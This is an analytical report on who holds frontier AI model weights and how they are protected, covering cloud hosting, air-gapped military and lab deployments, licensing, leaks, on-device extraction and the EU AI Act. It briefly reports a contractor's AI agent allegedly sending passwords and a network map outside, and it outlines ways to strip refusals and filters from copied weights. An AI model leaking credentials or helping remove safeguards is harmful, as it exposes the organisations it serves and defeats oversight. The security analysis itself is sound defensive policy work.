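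This clarification complicates Anthropic's reply. If only people with authorised access to the weights are sophisticated insiders, the promise covers a data centre manager without that access, and Anthropic has to be well protected against that manager. If everyone who can reach the machines is excluded from the promise, Anthropic kept it, but it offered no protection against many people who work for Anthropic's competitors. The employee thought, though he was not certain, that people without authorisation would find it difficult to take the weights. On his reading, whether Anthropic kept its promise depends on whether he was right.

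The critic mainly objected that the policy did not mean what readers thought it meant, and did not consider hosting the weights with partners reckless. The Anthropic employee agreed to push for clearer wording in the next version. He also argued that, at the models' current level of ability, the main danger was theft by terrorists or small groups, and that espionage by a large American company added little to that danger.

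In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which relies on published plans for improving safety and regular reports on risk. The new version drops the pledge to pause development if safeguards are inadequate. The consequences of missing a security standard are therefore less fixed than when the dispute began. The change does not affect who can physically reach the weights. The old wording still matters for judging whether Anthropic kept its promise in 2025.

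### American export rules

Sending weights from the United States to a data centre abroad can count as an export. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required a licence to send any country the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The rule made an exception for companies based in the United States or 18 allied countries.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would repeal the rule and not enforce it. No later rule specific to weights seems to have replaced it. An American company can therefore generally host a frontier model in an allied country without a licence for the weights. General restrictions still apply, including those on embargoed countries, blacklisted buyers and help with weapons of mass destruction. Controls on advanced chips also limit where a host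 can run a large model.

American policy has since moved towards promoting exports. A July 2025 executive order created a programme to sell foreign customers complete packages of American AI technology, including chips, models and security measures. More such sales would probably put more weights in foreign data centres, where the developer may find it harder to inspect the host or enforce a contract.

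Who holds the decryption key can also matter in export law. Under the general rules, sending or storing unclassified software or technology abroad is not an export if it stays strongly encrypted until it reaches its recipient and no third party, such as the cloud company, can decrypt it, with exceptions for some countries. This rule can cover an encrypted backup of the weights, but probably not a copy that a foreign host decrypts to answer customers' questions.

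## Closed models on customers' own and air-gapped machines

Some customers do not trust any cloud company with their documents and want to run the model on their own machines. If the model is closed, meaning the developer does not publish its weights, these customers receive a complete copy of the weights, which the developer wants to keep secret.

### Location and connection

Sellers use three overlapping terms:

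- On-premises deployment puts the model on machines in the customer's own building.
- Private-cloud deployment puts it on a cloud company's computers, in an area reserved for one customer.
- Air-gapped deployment puts it on a system with no network connection to the outside.

A machine is air-gapped if it is isolated from outside networks, whoever owns or runs it. A bank's own server may be online, and a cloud company may run an air-gapped data centre for a government.

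An air gap can also surround a large network. IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* describes SIPRNet and JWICS, the Pentagon's networks for classified and top-secret material, as air-gapped, although they link many sites. For a model developer, a network is air-gapped if it is disconnected from everything outside the customer's control, so a model on SIPRNet is air-gapped even if thousands of people can use it.

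| | Developer's own service | Customer's machine, online | Customer's machine, air-gapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's questions | Reach the developer | Can stay with the customer | Stay with the customer |
| Signs of misuse or theft | The developer can look for them | Whatever the software reports | Whatever the customer passes on |
| Updates | Immediate | Over the network, if the customer agrees | By hand, if the customer agrees |
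| Revocation | Immediate | By refusing to renew a key | By letting a licence expire |

An air gap also benefits the developer by keeping remote hackers away from the weights, so a copy in a guarded government building may be safer from foreign spies than the copies on the developer's own servers. But it doesn't protect the weights from the people who run the system, and it prevents the developer from monitoring how they use it.

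### The dispute over a kill switch

Anthropic has described this loss of control in court. Scientific American reports that its Claude models have been available on a platform from the defence contractor Palantir, at classification levels up to "secret", since late 2024. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk the following month.

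Government lawyers argued that Anthropic might switch Claude off, or send a harmful update, during a military operation it disapproved of. Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs the company's public-sector business, denied this in a filing described in WIRED's *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic had no back door or remote "kill switch", could not see what military users typed, and could update the model only if both the government and its cloud provider approved. Newsday reported that the company told an appeals court the same in April. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) adds that, according to the filing, the Pentagon can test models before deploying them.

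Anthropic had an interest in appearing powerless, since its case depended on not being a threat, but its account fits how isolated networks work. The Pentagon was less sure, and said it was working with cloud companies to stop Anthropic's leaders from changing the installed systems on their own. Testing before deployment could also miss a backdoor in the weights. The appeals court upheld the designation on 25 September, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* reports that Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October.

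Developers want to be able to revoke a model so they can stop a thief or an abusive customer, but a customer such as an army objects that the supplier could use revocation to disable its equipment in wartime.

### From delivery to deletion

Developers publish little about how they deliver closed models. The usual methods for distributing secret software suggest what a careful delivery would involve.

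The developer encrypts the weights, signs the file so that the customer can detect any alteration, and sends the decryption key by a different route from the drives. A developer with 20 customers, unlike one with a million phone users, can also watermark each copy with a different set of tiny, harmless changes to the weights, so that it can trace a leaked copy to the customer who received it.

A licence file specifies who may run the model, on which machines and until when. The model's software checks the developer's signature on the licence and won't start unless the signature is valid. On an air-gapped machine, the software checks the expiry date against the machine's clock, which the customer sets. To avoid relying on the clock, the licence can limit use instead, for example to a billion tokens, with a counter recording how many the model has produced. But an administrator who restores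 an old backup of the disk also restores the old count, unless the counter is kept in secure hardware that only lets it go up.

A 90-day licence lets the developer revoke access, though slowly, by declining to issue the next one. But a hospital could lose its model if the courier carrying the renewal is late. Customers with urgent work will ask for longer licences or a grace period, and each extra month weakens the developer's control.

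Someone needs root access during installation, which lets them read and change everything on the machine. If the customer's staff have it and the model runs on an unprotected accelerator, they can copy the decrypted weights from memory. Attested key release could stop them, but the key service would also have to be behind the air gap, next to servers that the customer can physically open.

Air-gapped machines receive updates on drives. Copying 1 TB takes about 17 minutes at 1 GB per second, so approval and scanning usually take longer than copying. Scanning matters because malicious software can cross an air gap on portable media, as Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, did on USB sticks. Classified sites normally treat a drive as classified once it has been connected to a classified system, so the drives and any records on them may never go back to the developer.

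When the customer stops using the model, the quickest way to delete it is to destroy every copy of the key. The customer can also overwrite or shred the drives and sign a certificate confirming it. But a certificate covers only the drives it lists, and proof of deletion would have to show that no usable copy remains anywhere. Secure hardware could sign a statement that it had erased the key, which would be good evidence if neither the key nor the decrypted weights had ever left that hardware. If an administrator was ever able to read the weights, no later inspection can rule out an earlier copy.

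The Pentagon's break with Anthropic makes this a practical question. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Vincent (2026) quotes a senior official saying that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other companies' models. There seems to be no public account of who will delete the copies of Claude, or how Anthropic will know they have been deleted.

### OpenAI's model at Los Alamos

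The best-known delivery of closed weights to an isolated site was to Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, which designs nuclear weapons. Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (January 2025) reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to install o1, or another of OpenAI's o-series reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, on the lab's Venado supercomputer. The lab said from the start that it would move Venado to a classified network.

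Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* describes how an OpenAI representative arrived in May 2025 with armed guards and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3. Researchers first used the model for many kinds of science. In August, the laboratory moved the supercomputer, Venado, to a secure network for weapons research, which cut off some of the unclassified projects.

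The briefcase story seems to have first appeared in that article, which Joshua Keating published on 2 April 2026, almost a year after the delivery. He visited the laboratory in January 2026, so he did not see the briefcases arrive, and he does not name a source for the description. A post by van der Weij on the forum LessWrong quotes the same passage, so it does not independently confirm the story. The story rests on one article, but it is plausible because a closed site needs some physical delivery and Keating interviewed the people who run the computers.

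Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced on 28 August that Venado was running o3 and had moved to a classified network "earlier this year". NNSA (2025), the federal agency responsible for nuclear weapons, referred only to o-series models.

The company Triad National Security manages the laboratory for NNSA. Scientists at two other weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore in California and Sandia, also use Venado, so the isolated network extends well beyond the room with the computer. Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* reports that OpenAI researchers with security clearances would review selected uses and advise on safety.

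By the four questions used for cloud partners, the laboratory has almost complete custody of the weights. It stores the file and operates the machine, and staff at three laboratories may use the model. It probably also holds the key, although no public document mentions one. Vox describes the laboratory's computers as a closed system with no connection to the wider internet. There is no public information on whether the stored weights are encrypted, whether Venado attests its software, when the licence ends or what happens to the weights afterwards. Weapons laboratories normally keep such details secret, so the lack of information is not evidence that protection is missing.

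The case also shows how quickly an isolated model can fall behind. Three weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5, the laboratory's announcement described o3 as OpenAI's latest reasoning model.

### What other companies offer

Google announced in April 2025 that its Gemini models would run on Google Distributed Cloud, a package of hardware and software that customers install in their own buildings. The package has an air-gapped version. Nvidia, which supplies the accelerators, said its confidential computing would hide customers' prompts and protect the model from unauthorised access. Of the offers compared here, this one has the clearest public claim that technology protects the weights from the customer. That protection still depends on secure hardware kept where the customer could try to tamper with it undisturbed.

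In May 2024, Microsoft said it had put GPT-4 in a cloud cut off from the internet for American intelligence agencies. Microsoft keeps control of the machines, so the weights stay with a company that already has broad rights to OpenAI's models.

Mistral and the Canadian developer Cohere both let customers run models on the customers' own infrastructure. When Mistral introduced Mistral Large in February 2024, it openly offered these customers access to the weights. Cohere sells Command A, a 2025 model, to businesses and has also published its weights for non-commercial use. A company that installs Command A is buying permission to use it commercially, since its administrators could download the same weights that root access exposes.

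| Offer | Who operates the machine | Who has root access | Protection of the weights from the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud, air-gapped | Google, a partner or the customer | Probably the operator | Confidential computing, according to Nvidia |
| OpenAI's models in Microsoft's isolated clouds | Microsoft | Probably Microsoft's cleared staff | Not public |
| Cohere's private deployments | The customer or its cloud company | Probably the customer | Not public, and unnecessary for published models |
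| Mistral's self-deployment | The customer | The customer | None when the customer receives the weights |
| o3 on Venado | The laboratory | Probably the laboratory | Not public |

Most of the contracts are confidential, but licences of this kind usually forbid the customer to move the weights to other machines, pass them on, or train a competing model on the model's outputs. If the machines are air-gapped, the developer must either trust the customer to comply or negotiate a right to inspect.

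### Classified deployments in 2026

OpenAI agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified network soon after Anthropic's negotiations failed. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't*, OpenAI described a service that runs only in the cloud, with filters that OpenAI controls and updates and security-cleared OpenAI engineers on hand. The company said it would not supply models without safety training or put models on edge devices, meaning hardware in the field that might control a weapon.

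On this account, OpenAI has more control over a classified model than Anthropic says it ever had. That control makes OpenAI better able to notice misuse but also gives it more ways to interfere, which the Pentagon said it feared from Anthropic. It is unclear from the published description what would happen if a filter blocked something the department considered lawful and urgent.

By September, military users of Maven, a Palantir system for analysing intelligence and planning operations, had both ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Emil Michael, the official Vincent quotes, said that depending on a single model had been a mistake. Using several suppliers makes the Pentagon less dependent on any one of them, but it also puts more companies' weights in classified systems. Nobody seems to have published who holds the keys to Grok there.

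### Is a trusted customer protection enough?

Los Alamos keeps nuclear secrets on the same computers as the model, would lose access to future models if it leaked one, and has no plans to sell a competing product. A developer might argue that these facts make technical protection against such a customer unnecessary, but the argument is weaker for everyone who can reach the weights through the laboratory than for the laboratory as a whole.

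RAND counts two leaks of frontier models, and one of them came through a customer. In January 2024, an unfamiliar model called Miqu appeared on Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an over-enthusiastic employee of an early customer had leaked a watermarked version of an old Mistral model. The other leak, of Meta's model in 2023, began about a week after Meta started sending the weights to approved researchers. Nobody seems to have broken into the developer's systems in either case.

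A developer might trust every one of its customers and still expect the weights to leak, because small risks per person add up. Suppose 20 customers each have 10 administrators who can read the weights, and each administrator has a 0.1% chance per year of leaking them. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or 18%, in a year, and 45% over three years. The 0.1% is only an illustration.

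Guards and clearances reduce the risk but don't remove it. In 2006, police on a drug raid near Los Alamos found classified documents from the laboratory, some on portable drives, that a subcontractor's employee had taken home. A frontier model is far larger than those documents, but a modern portable drive can hold several terabytes.

Subcontractors also bring in tools the customer has not approved. According to IBTimes UK's summary of a WIRED investigation, an Accenture contractor allegedly connected a personal AI agent to a Pentagon system for about two months. The agent apparently sent passwords and a map of the network to an outside website. Accenture says an independent investigation found the allegations without merit. The system was on an unclassified network with an internet connection, and no weights were involved, so the case is more relevant to contractors' habits than to the safety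 of isolated models.

A government customer can also have the power to change the terms. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the department had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry, to force Anthropic to remove its safeguards. With a private customer abroad, the danger is that the customer's own government could seize the servers, which a contract with an American developer would not prevent.

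If a customer goes bankrupt, its machines can pass to someone who never signed the model's licence. In 2018, a security researcher reported that servers from NCIX, a bankrupt Canadian computer retailer, were on sale with unencrypted customer records still on them. A liquidator could likewise sell a server without knowing that it contains a licensed model. If the weights are encrypted and the key has expired or is stored elsewhere, the buyer can't use the model.

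If the developer goes bankrupt, a customer whose licence needs renewing every 90 days would lose the model. Business customers often deal with this risk by having a neutral company hold a supplier's source code and release it if the supplier fails. A neutral company could hold a permanent licence key in the same way, which would reassure the customer but add another organisation from which the key could leak.

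### Safeguards without usage data

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can look for misuse across many accounts, ban users and adjust its filters within hours. When the model runs on a customer's air-gapped machines, the developer has to rely on what it delivered with the model and on what the customer agrees to do.

A model delivered to a customer's machine keeps its trained refusals, because they are part of the weights. The customer can negotiate for fewer refusals before delivery. A public records lawsuit revealed that the American military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates" (Biddle, 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*). Anthropic has also built models for classified work, called Claude Gov, which it says refuse less often when handling classified material. There are good reasons to reduce refusals, since an analyst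 studying a terrorist group has to ask about bombs. After delivery, a customer with root access can retrain the model to remove the remaining refusals.

The developer can also supply filters that check questions and answers on the customer's machine. These need updates as people find new ways around them. If updates arrive on drives every 90 days, a weakness discovered at a random moment stays unpatched for 45 days on average, plus the time the customer takes to test the update. An administrator can switch the filters off, unless the secure hardware runs the model only when they are on.

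Usage records can stay on site for people with security clearances to review. This comes closest to replacing the data that the developer no longer receives, because a reviewer can spot patterns that aren't visible in any single question. The value of the review depends on who chooses the records and whom the reviewer works for. A developer's employee, like those in OpenAI's agreement, can report back within the limits of secrecy law. If the customer's staff review the records, they are checking their own employer.

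A developer that cannot see customers' prompts may learn about misuse only from the news. Scientific American cites a Wall Street Journal report that American forces used Claude, through Palantir, in the January 2026 raid that captured Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela. If Anthropic cannot see military users' prompts, it could not have checked that report against its own records.

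## When shipping a model amounts to releasing its weights

OpenAI knows which laboratory holds its copy of o3, but a company that puts a model on 100 million phones does not know who most of the holders are. Some of them will be able and willing to copy the weights.

A developer makes a de facto release when it distributes weights in a way that it should expect will make a usable copy public, even though it never agreed to publish them. Because the definition depends on what the developer should expect, a de facto release can happen on the day a phone containing the weights goes on sale, before anyone has copied them.

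An open licence gives people legal permission to use, change and share a model. A leak or a theft can make weights public without giving anyone that permission. In a leak, someone with authorised access passes the weights on, as an employee of one of Mistral's customers did, whereas a thief takes them without authorisation.

Apple's small built-in models are hard to classify. Apple distributes many of them unencrypted in system images that anyone can download, so people can get the weights without a leak or theft. But Apple has not licensed the models for other uses, and Agyemang and colleagues, who collected them, treated the weights as Apple's property and did not pass them on. By the definition above, distributing models this way is a de facto release, even if Apple does not consider it one.

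### The argument for treating shipped weights as public

The argument has four steps:

1. If a model runs on very many devices, someone will extract it and share it.
2. Nobody can recall the copies.
3. People who have a copy can remove its safeguards.
4. The developer should therefore judge the model's risks before shipping it as if the weights were public.

The second step is the least controversial. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) points out that a developer also cannot make sure that all public copies receive safety updates. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that the choice of release channel matters especially, because a developer cannot revoke an open release. The channels range from server access, through copies for approved researchers, to open publication. Extraction can move a model from the closed end of this range to the open end without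 the developer's consent.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists five properties of openly downloadable models, taken from a 2024 paper by Kapoor and colleagues. A closed model on a phone already has some of these properties.

| Property of open weights | Closed model on a phone | After someone posts a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Broader access | Anyone with the phone can ask questions | Anyone can download the weights |
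| Easier customisation | Only as the developer allows | Unrestricted, if the copy is retrainable |
| Running and adapting the model locally | Runs inside the product | Runs in any compatible software |
| The developer can't withdraw access | An update can disable the feature | Nothing reaches the copies |
| The developer can't monitor use | The developer sees what the device reports | The developer sees nothing |

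The third step depends on where the safeguards are. Simon (2026), in *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*, observed Apple's larger on-device model running on a Mac. Two safety models, with 300 million weights each, ran in a separate process, and their names suggest that they screen requests. An attacker who copied only the main model would leave both behind. Refusals trained into the main model would remain unless the attacker could retrain it.

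Treating shipment as a release of the weights affects how a developer should assess a model, but does not rule out shipping it. The *International AI Safety Report* describes a broad consensus that people should judge openness by its marginal risk, which is how much a release adds to the risk from existing models and other technologies. A developer that assumes its weights will become public still has to ask what people could do with them that they cannot already do.

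### The chance of at least one extraction

Suppose each of *n* devices has the same chance *p* that its holder extracts the weights and posts them during the model's useful life. If the chances are independent, the chance that at least one holder does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each of 100 million devices has a one-in-a-million chance of having its weights extracted, the developer should expect about 100 extractions. The chance of no extractions is *e*⁻¹⁰⁰, or less than one in 10⁴³. To reduce the overall chance of extraction to 1%, the developer would need to lower the chance on each device to about one in ten billion.

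These device counts are realistic. *Gemma 4* (McCullough, 2026) reports that Gemini Nano is available on more than 140 million devices. *On-device GenAI in Chrome, Chromebook Plus, and Pixel Watch with LiteRT-LM* (Chen and Iyengar, 2025) reports that Google's software for running such models reaches hundreds of millions of devices.

With 20 business partners and a 1% chance of a leak from each, the same formula puts the chance of at least one leak at 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Having only a few holders helps a lot, even if each is far more likely to leak the weights than a typical phone owner.

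The calculation for phones is misleading, however, because the chances are not independent when every phone of the same type has the same defences. If nobody can defeat those defences, the weights are safe on all 100 million phones, but if someone publishes a method that works, the weights are exposed on every one.

In the extreme case, either every phone loses the weights or none does. If the chance on each phone is one in a million, the chance of at least one extraction is then also one in a million. The same average chance per phone is therefore compatible with almost any chance of at least one extraction. For the 20 partners, the chance of at least one leak has a much narrower range, from 1% if they can only leak together to 20% if no two can leak together.

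A better estimate starts with the chance that someone finds a working method while the model still matters. For illustration, if a developer puts this chance at 60%, and the chance that someone then posts the weights at 90%, the chance of a public copy is 54%. Shipping to more phones increases the number of skilled people who might look for a method, but it doesn't make a sound defence fail.

If a phone decrypts the weights into ordinary memory, a method for extracting them almost certainly exists. The known extractions from Chrome and Android support this first step of the argument. The step is weaker for a model whose weights never leave good secure hardware, because the developer has to estimate how long the hardware will withstand attack.

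Phones, tablets and televisions can also contain the same file. Agyemang and colleagues compared 22 iPadOS models stored in one of Apple's formats with the iPhone versions and found all of them identical. Of 100 compiled models on Apple TV, 51 were identical to copies on Apple's other systems, and another 33 had identical descriptions. An attacker can choose whichever device is easiest to open, so protecting a model well on a new phone does little if an older or weaker device also contains it.

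The partners' risks of a leak are also linked. They may all have installed the model with the same flawed software, which would expose them all at once. On the other hand, a leak from one could prompt the others to check their security.

### When open models are nearly as good

Critics can point out that most thieves would gain little from a small model. Apple (2025) had people compare the answers of its 3-billion-weight model with those of open models. They rated it above Qwen-2.5-3B and about level with two slightly larger models, Qwen-3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, in English. Apple ran the comparison itself, but it had no obvious reason to make its model look worse.

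Apple's newer and larger model, AFM 3 Core Advanced, does not seem to change this much. Simon gave it and three open models the same 20 maths problems, and it came last. That is weak evidence about its general ability, since Apple advises developers not to use it for maths.

Someone who wants a larger model that runs on a phone can also get one without stealing it. MacRumors' *Apple Exploring Ways to Run Much Larger AI Models Directly on iPhones* (2026) reports that the startup PrismML had compressed Qwen 3.6, an open model from Alibaba with 27 billion weights, to run entirely on an iPhone 17 Pro. PrismML released the compressed model, Bonsai 27B, on 14 July (Hall, *PrismML releases Bonsai 27B*, 2026).

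This is a good reason to ship many small models, but it does not refute the argument. A developer who decides that a public copy would do little harm has already followed the fourth step by judging the model as if its weights were public.

The objection fails for a model that can do something harmful that open models cannot. In August 2025, the gap between open and closed models was small on at least one test of practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological risks. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* cites OpenAI's finding that gpt-oss-120b, its larger open model, scored 1.2 percentage points below its closed frontier model. Open models from two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, did about as well. The result is more than a year old, and a developer would need current results for every serious danger.

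The developer may still lose a lot when criminals gain little. A rival that wants to copy the product may find its task-specific tuning useful even if the model's general ability is ordinary.

### Law, friction and better hardware

Licences and property rights still bind people who have something to lose. Apple's licence forbids reverse engineering, and Simon complied with it. He measured which parts of the model files the Mac read, how much power it used and how it answered, without opening the files or reading memory.

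A company that built a product on extracted weights would take a larger risk. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* describes methods for identifying which base model another model was derived from, and for watermarking weights so that a copy remains recognisable after someone changes it. The original developer could use these methods to support a lawsuit.

It is unclear which rights a court would recognise. Copyright in weights is unsettled, since a training program produces the numbers and many countries' laws require a human author. Trade secret law protects only information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. American law generally allows people to take apart a product they obtained lawfully, although a licence may forbid it. Legal claims can still deter an established company, but they barely affect an anonymous criminal. A de facto release is therefore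 closer to open publication in its danger to the public than in its harm to the developer.

The same rules can also keep honest researchers away. Apple has not published a model card (a document describing what a model is and how it performs) for Core Advanced, so Simon had to assemble one from the outside. Developers who publish weights openly often release documentation and test results too, which helps others find flaws. A de facto release may give criminals the weights without telling people who respect the licence much about the model.

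Extracting and converting a shipped model takes effort, which can delay misuse. If the model is six months ahead of open models and extracting it takes eight months, the copy will offer little that open models don't by the time it appears. But once someone posts a converted copy, everyone else can download it.

Better hardware could also weaken the first step of the argument, even before every customer has it. Apple offers AFM 3 Core Advanced only on Macs and some recent iPhones, according to *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*. A developer could likewise offer a sensitive model only on phones with strong secure hardware.

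That protection would have to last as long as the weights remained dangerous. A developer can update the software on phones it has already sold but cannot replace their chips, and an attacker can keep an encrypted file for years until someone finds a flaw.

### Choosing what to ship

A developer that expects a model's weights to become public can ship a model that would do less harm if released. The simplest option is a smaller model, with a server handling the requests it can't. Distillation makes the small model better at its tasks but also gives it some of the larger model's other abilities, so the developer has to test what it learned.

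The developer can also keep adapters on a server, so that someone who steals the weights from a device gets only the general model. Chrome and Apple's systems instead put adapters on the device. Simon measured 28.7 MiB (30 MB) of changeable weights in one of Apple's adapters. A file of that size might fit in the secure memory of an Arm phone, which is usually 16 to 64 MB according to earlier research, so an adapter is much easier to protect than a whole model. However, Apple's devices use different hardware, and running the adapter would need some extra memory.

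Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data is harder to undo than training a model to refuse. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The models still lacked much of this knowledge after the researchers retrained them on 300 million tokens of such text. But they could use the missing information if someone supplied it in a question. The method also works poorly for abilities such as programming, where attackers and defenders use the same knowledge.

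Finally, the developer can publish the model openly. This means giving up control, but other people can then study and improve the model, and nobody gains anything by extracting it.

### Gemini Nano and Gemma

Google has moved close to this last choice on Android. In April 2026, it published Gemma 4 under the Apache licence, which allows people to use, change and sell the model. McCullough calls Gemma 4 the base model for Gemini Nano 4. According to 9to5Google's *Google previews Gemini Nano 4 for Android AICore, coming this year* (2026), the phone model comes in two versions: Fast, based on Gemma 4 E2B, and Full, based on E4B. E2B and E4B are the two smallest Gemma 4 models. Chou and Chang told developers in *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview* (2026) that code written for Gemma 4 will also work on phones with Gemini Nano 4.

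Anyone can therefore legally download the foundation of Gemini Nano 4. Someone who extracted the phone version would gain only Google's further tuning and any adapters. The public download probably makes extraction both less rewarding and easier. In 2024, users failed to fit Gemini Nano's weights into Gemma's architecture, but they would now know much more about what to look for.

Google seems to have been moving in this direction since at least May 2025, when *Announcing Gemma 3n preview* (Gonzalez and Shivanna, 2025) described a new architecture meant to improve Gemini Nano as well as Gemma. Gonzalez and Shivanna did not present it as a response to extraction. The announcements of Gemma 4 also stress the practical benefit to developers, who can build apps before the phones arrive.

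### Apple's AFM 3 models

Apple has kept its on-device models closed. One of them, AFM 3 Core, has 3 billion weights. According to Apple, the larger Core Advanced is kept in the device's storage and uses only 1 to 4 billion of its 20 billion weights at a time, selected for each prompt.

Simon has since located the storage file on a Mac. It takes up 4.95 GB, or about 2 bits for each of the 20 billion weights. Core Advanced is therefore findable in the sense used earlier, but Simon did not check whether the file was encrypted.

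Apple also stopped offering adapter training to outside developers, which closed one possible route to its weights. According to Simon, Apple dropped developers' adapters in the 2026 systems but still uses its own. He assumes it did so because every new base model would break the old adapters. There is no public evidence that Apple did it to protect the weights.

Google also has an interest in these models. Apple's vice president of AI, Amar Subramanya, said they were "refined using outputs from Gemini frontier models", according to MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant*. Someone who extracts Core Advanced would get some of what it learned from Gemini, in a form small enough for a phone, but not Gemini's weights. A 20-billion-weight model can hold only part of a frontier model's ability.

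### OpenAI's open-weight models

OpenAI published gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, also under the Apache licence. The smaller model runs on a computer with 16 GB of memory.

Before publishing the models, OpenAI retrained gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then tested the result. OpenAI judged that even this version did not reach the "High" capability level in its safety framework.

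This test is the most direct way to judge a model as if its weights were public, because it shows what an attacker could turn the model into. A developer could run the same test before putting a closed model on phones. Without a model card for Core Advanced, outsiders cannot tell whether Apple ran it.

| | Gemini Nano 4 | AFM 3 Core Advanced | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it runs | Android phones | Macs and the most powerful recent iPhones | Any computer with enough memory |
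| Public weights | The base model, but not Google's tuned version | None | All |
| Permission to modify | For the base model | None | Yes |
| What extraction would add | Google's tuning and adapters | The whole model | Nothing |

### Safety frameworks and the EU AI Act

Developers' safety frameworks set out how to handle models that reach dangerous levels of ability. The first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, recommended stronger security for such models because people who obtained the weights could remove the safeguards. By that standard, shipping such a model on millions of customers' phones would be very hard to justify, since no phone is as secure as a guarded data centre.

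The introductory text of the European Union's AI Act lists direct downloads and physical copies among the ways to place a general-purpose model on the market. It also treats a model as on the market once its developer sells a product containing it. A closed language model on a phone can therefore fall under the Act even if no one publishes the weights.

The Act exempts developers from some of its documentation requirements if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, architecture and information on use. The exemption does not cover models that pose a systemic risk. Gemma 4 could plausibly qualify. A closed phone model would not qualify merely because someone had extracted its weights, so its developer would still have to provide the documentation.

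The strictest duties, including adequate cybersecurity for the model, apply to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate of the number of calculations is

6 × weights × training tokens

Apple trained its 2025 server model on 14 trillion tokens of text. If a phone model with 3 billion weights used the same amount, training would take about 2.5 × 10²³ calculations, a fortieth of the threshold. Even training a model that used all of its 20 billion weights for every token would take about 1.7 × 10²⁴ calculations, a sixth of the threshold. These estimates leave out any computing spent on a larger model used to help train the small one. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and the criteria it may consider include the number of users.

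Developers that sign the EU AI Act's code of practice, published in July 2025, commit to protecting the weights of models with systemic risk, except for a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. If a phone model ever came under these duties, its developer would have to protect the weights only while the model was at least as capable as the best open ones.
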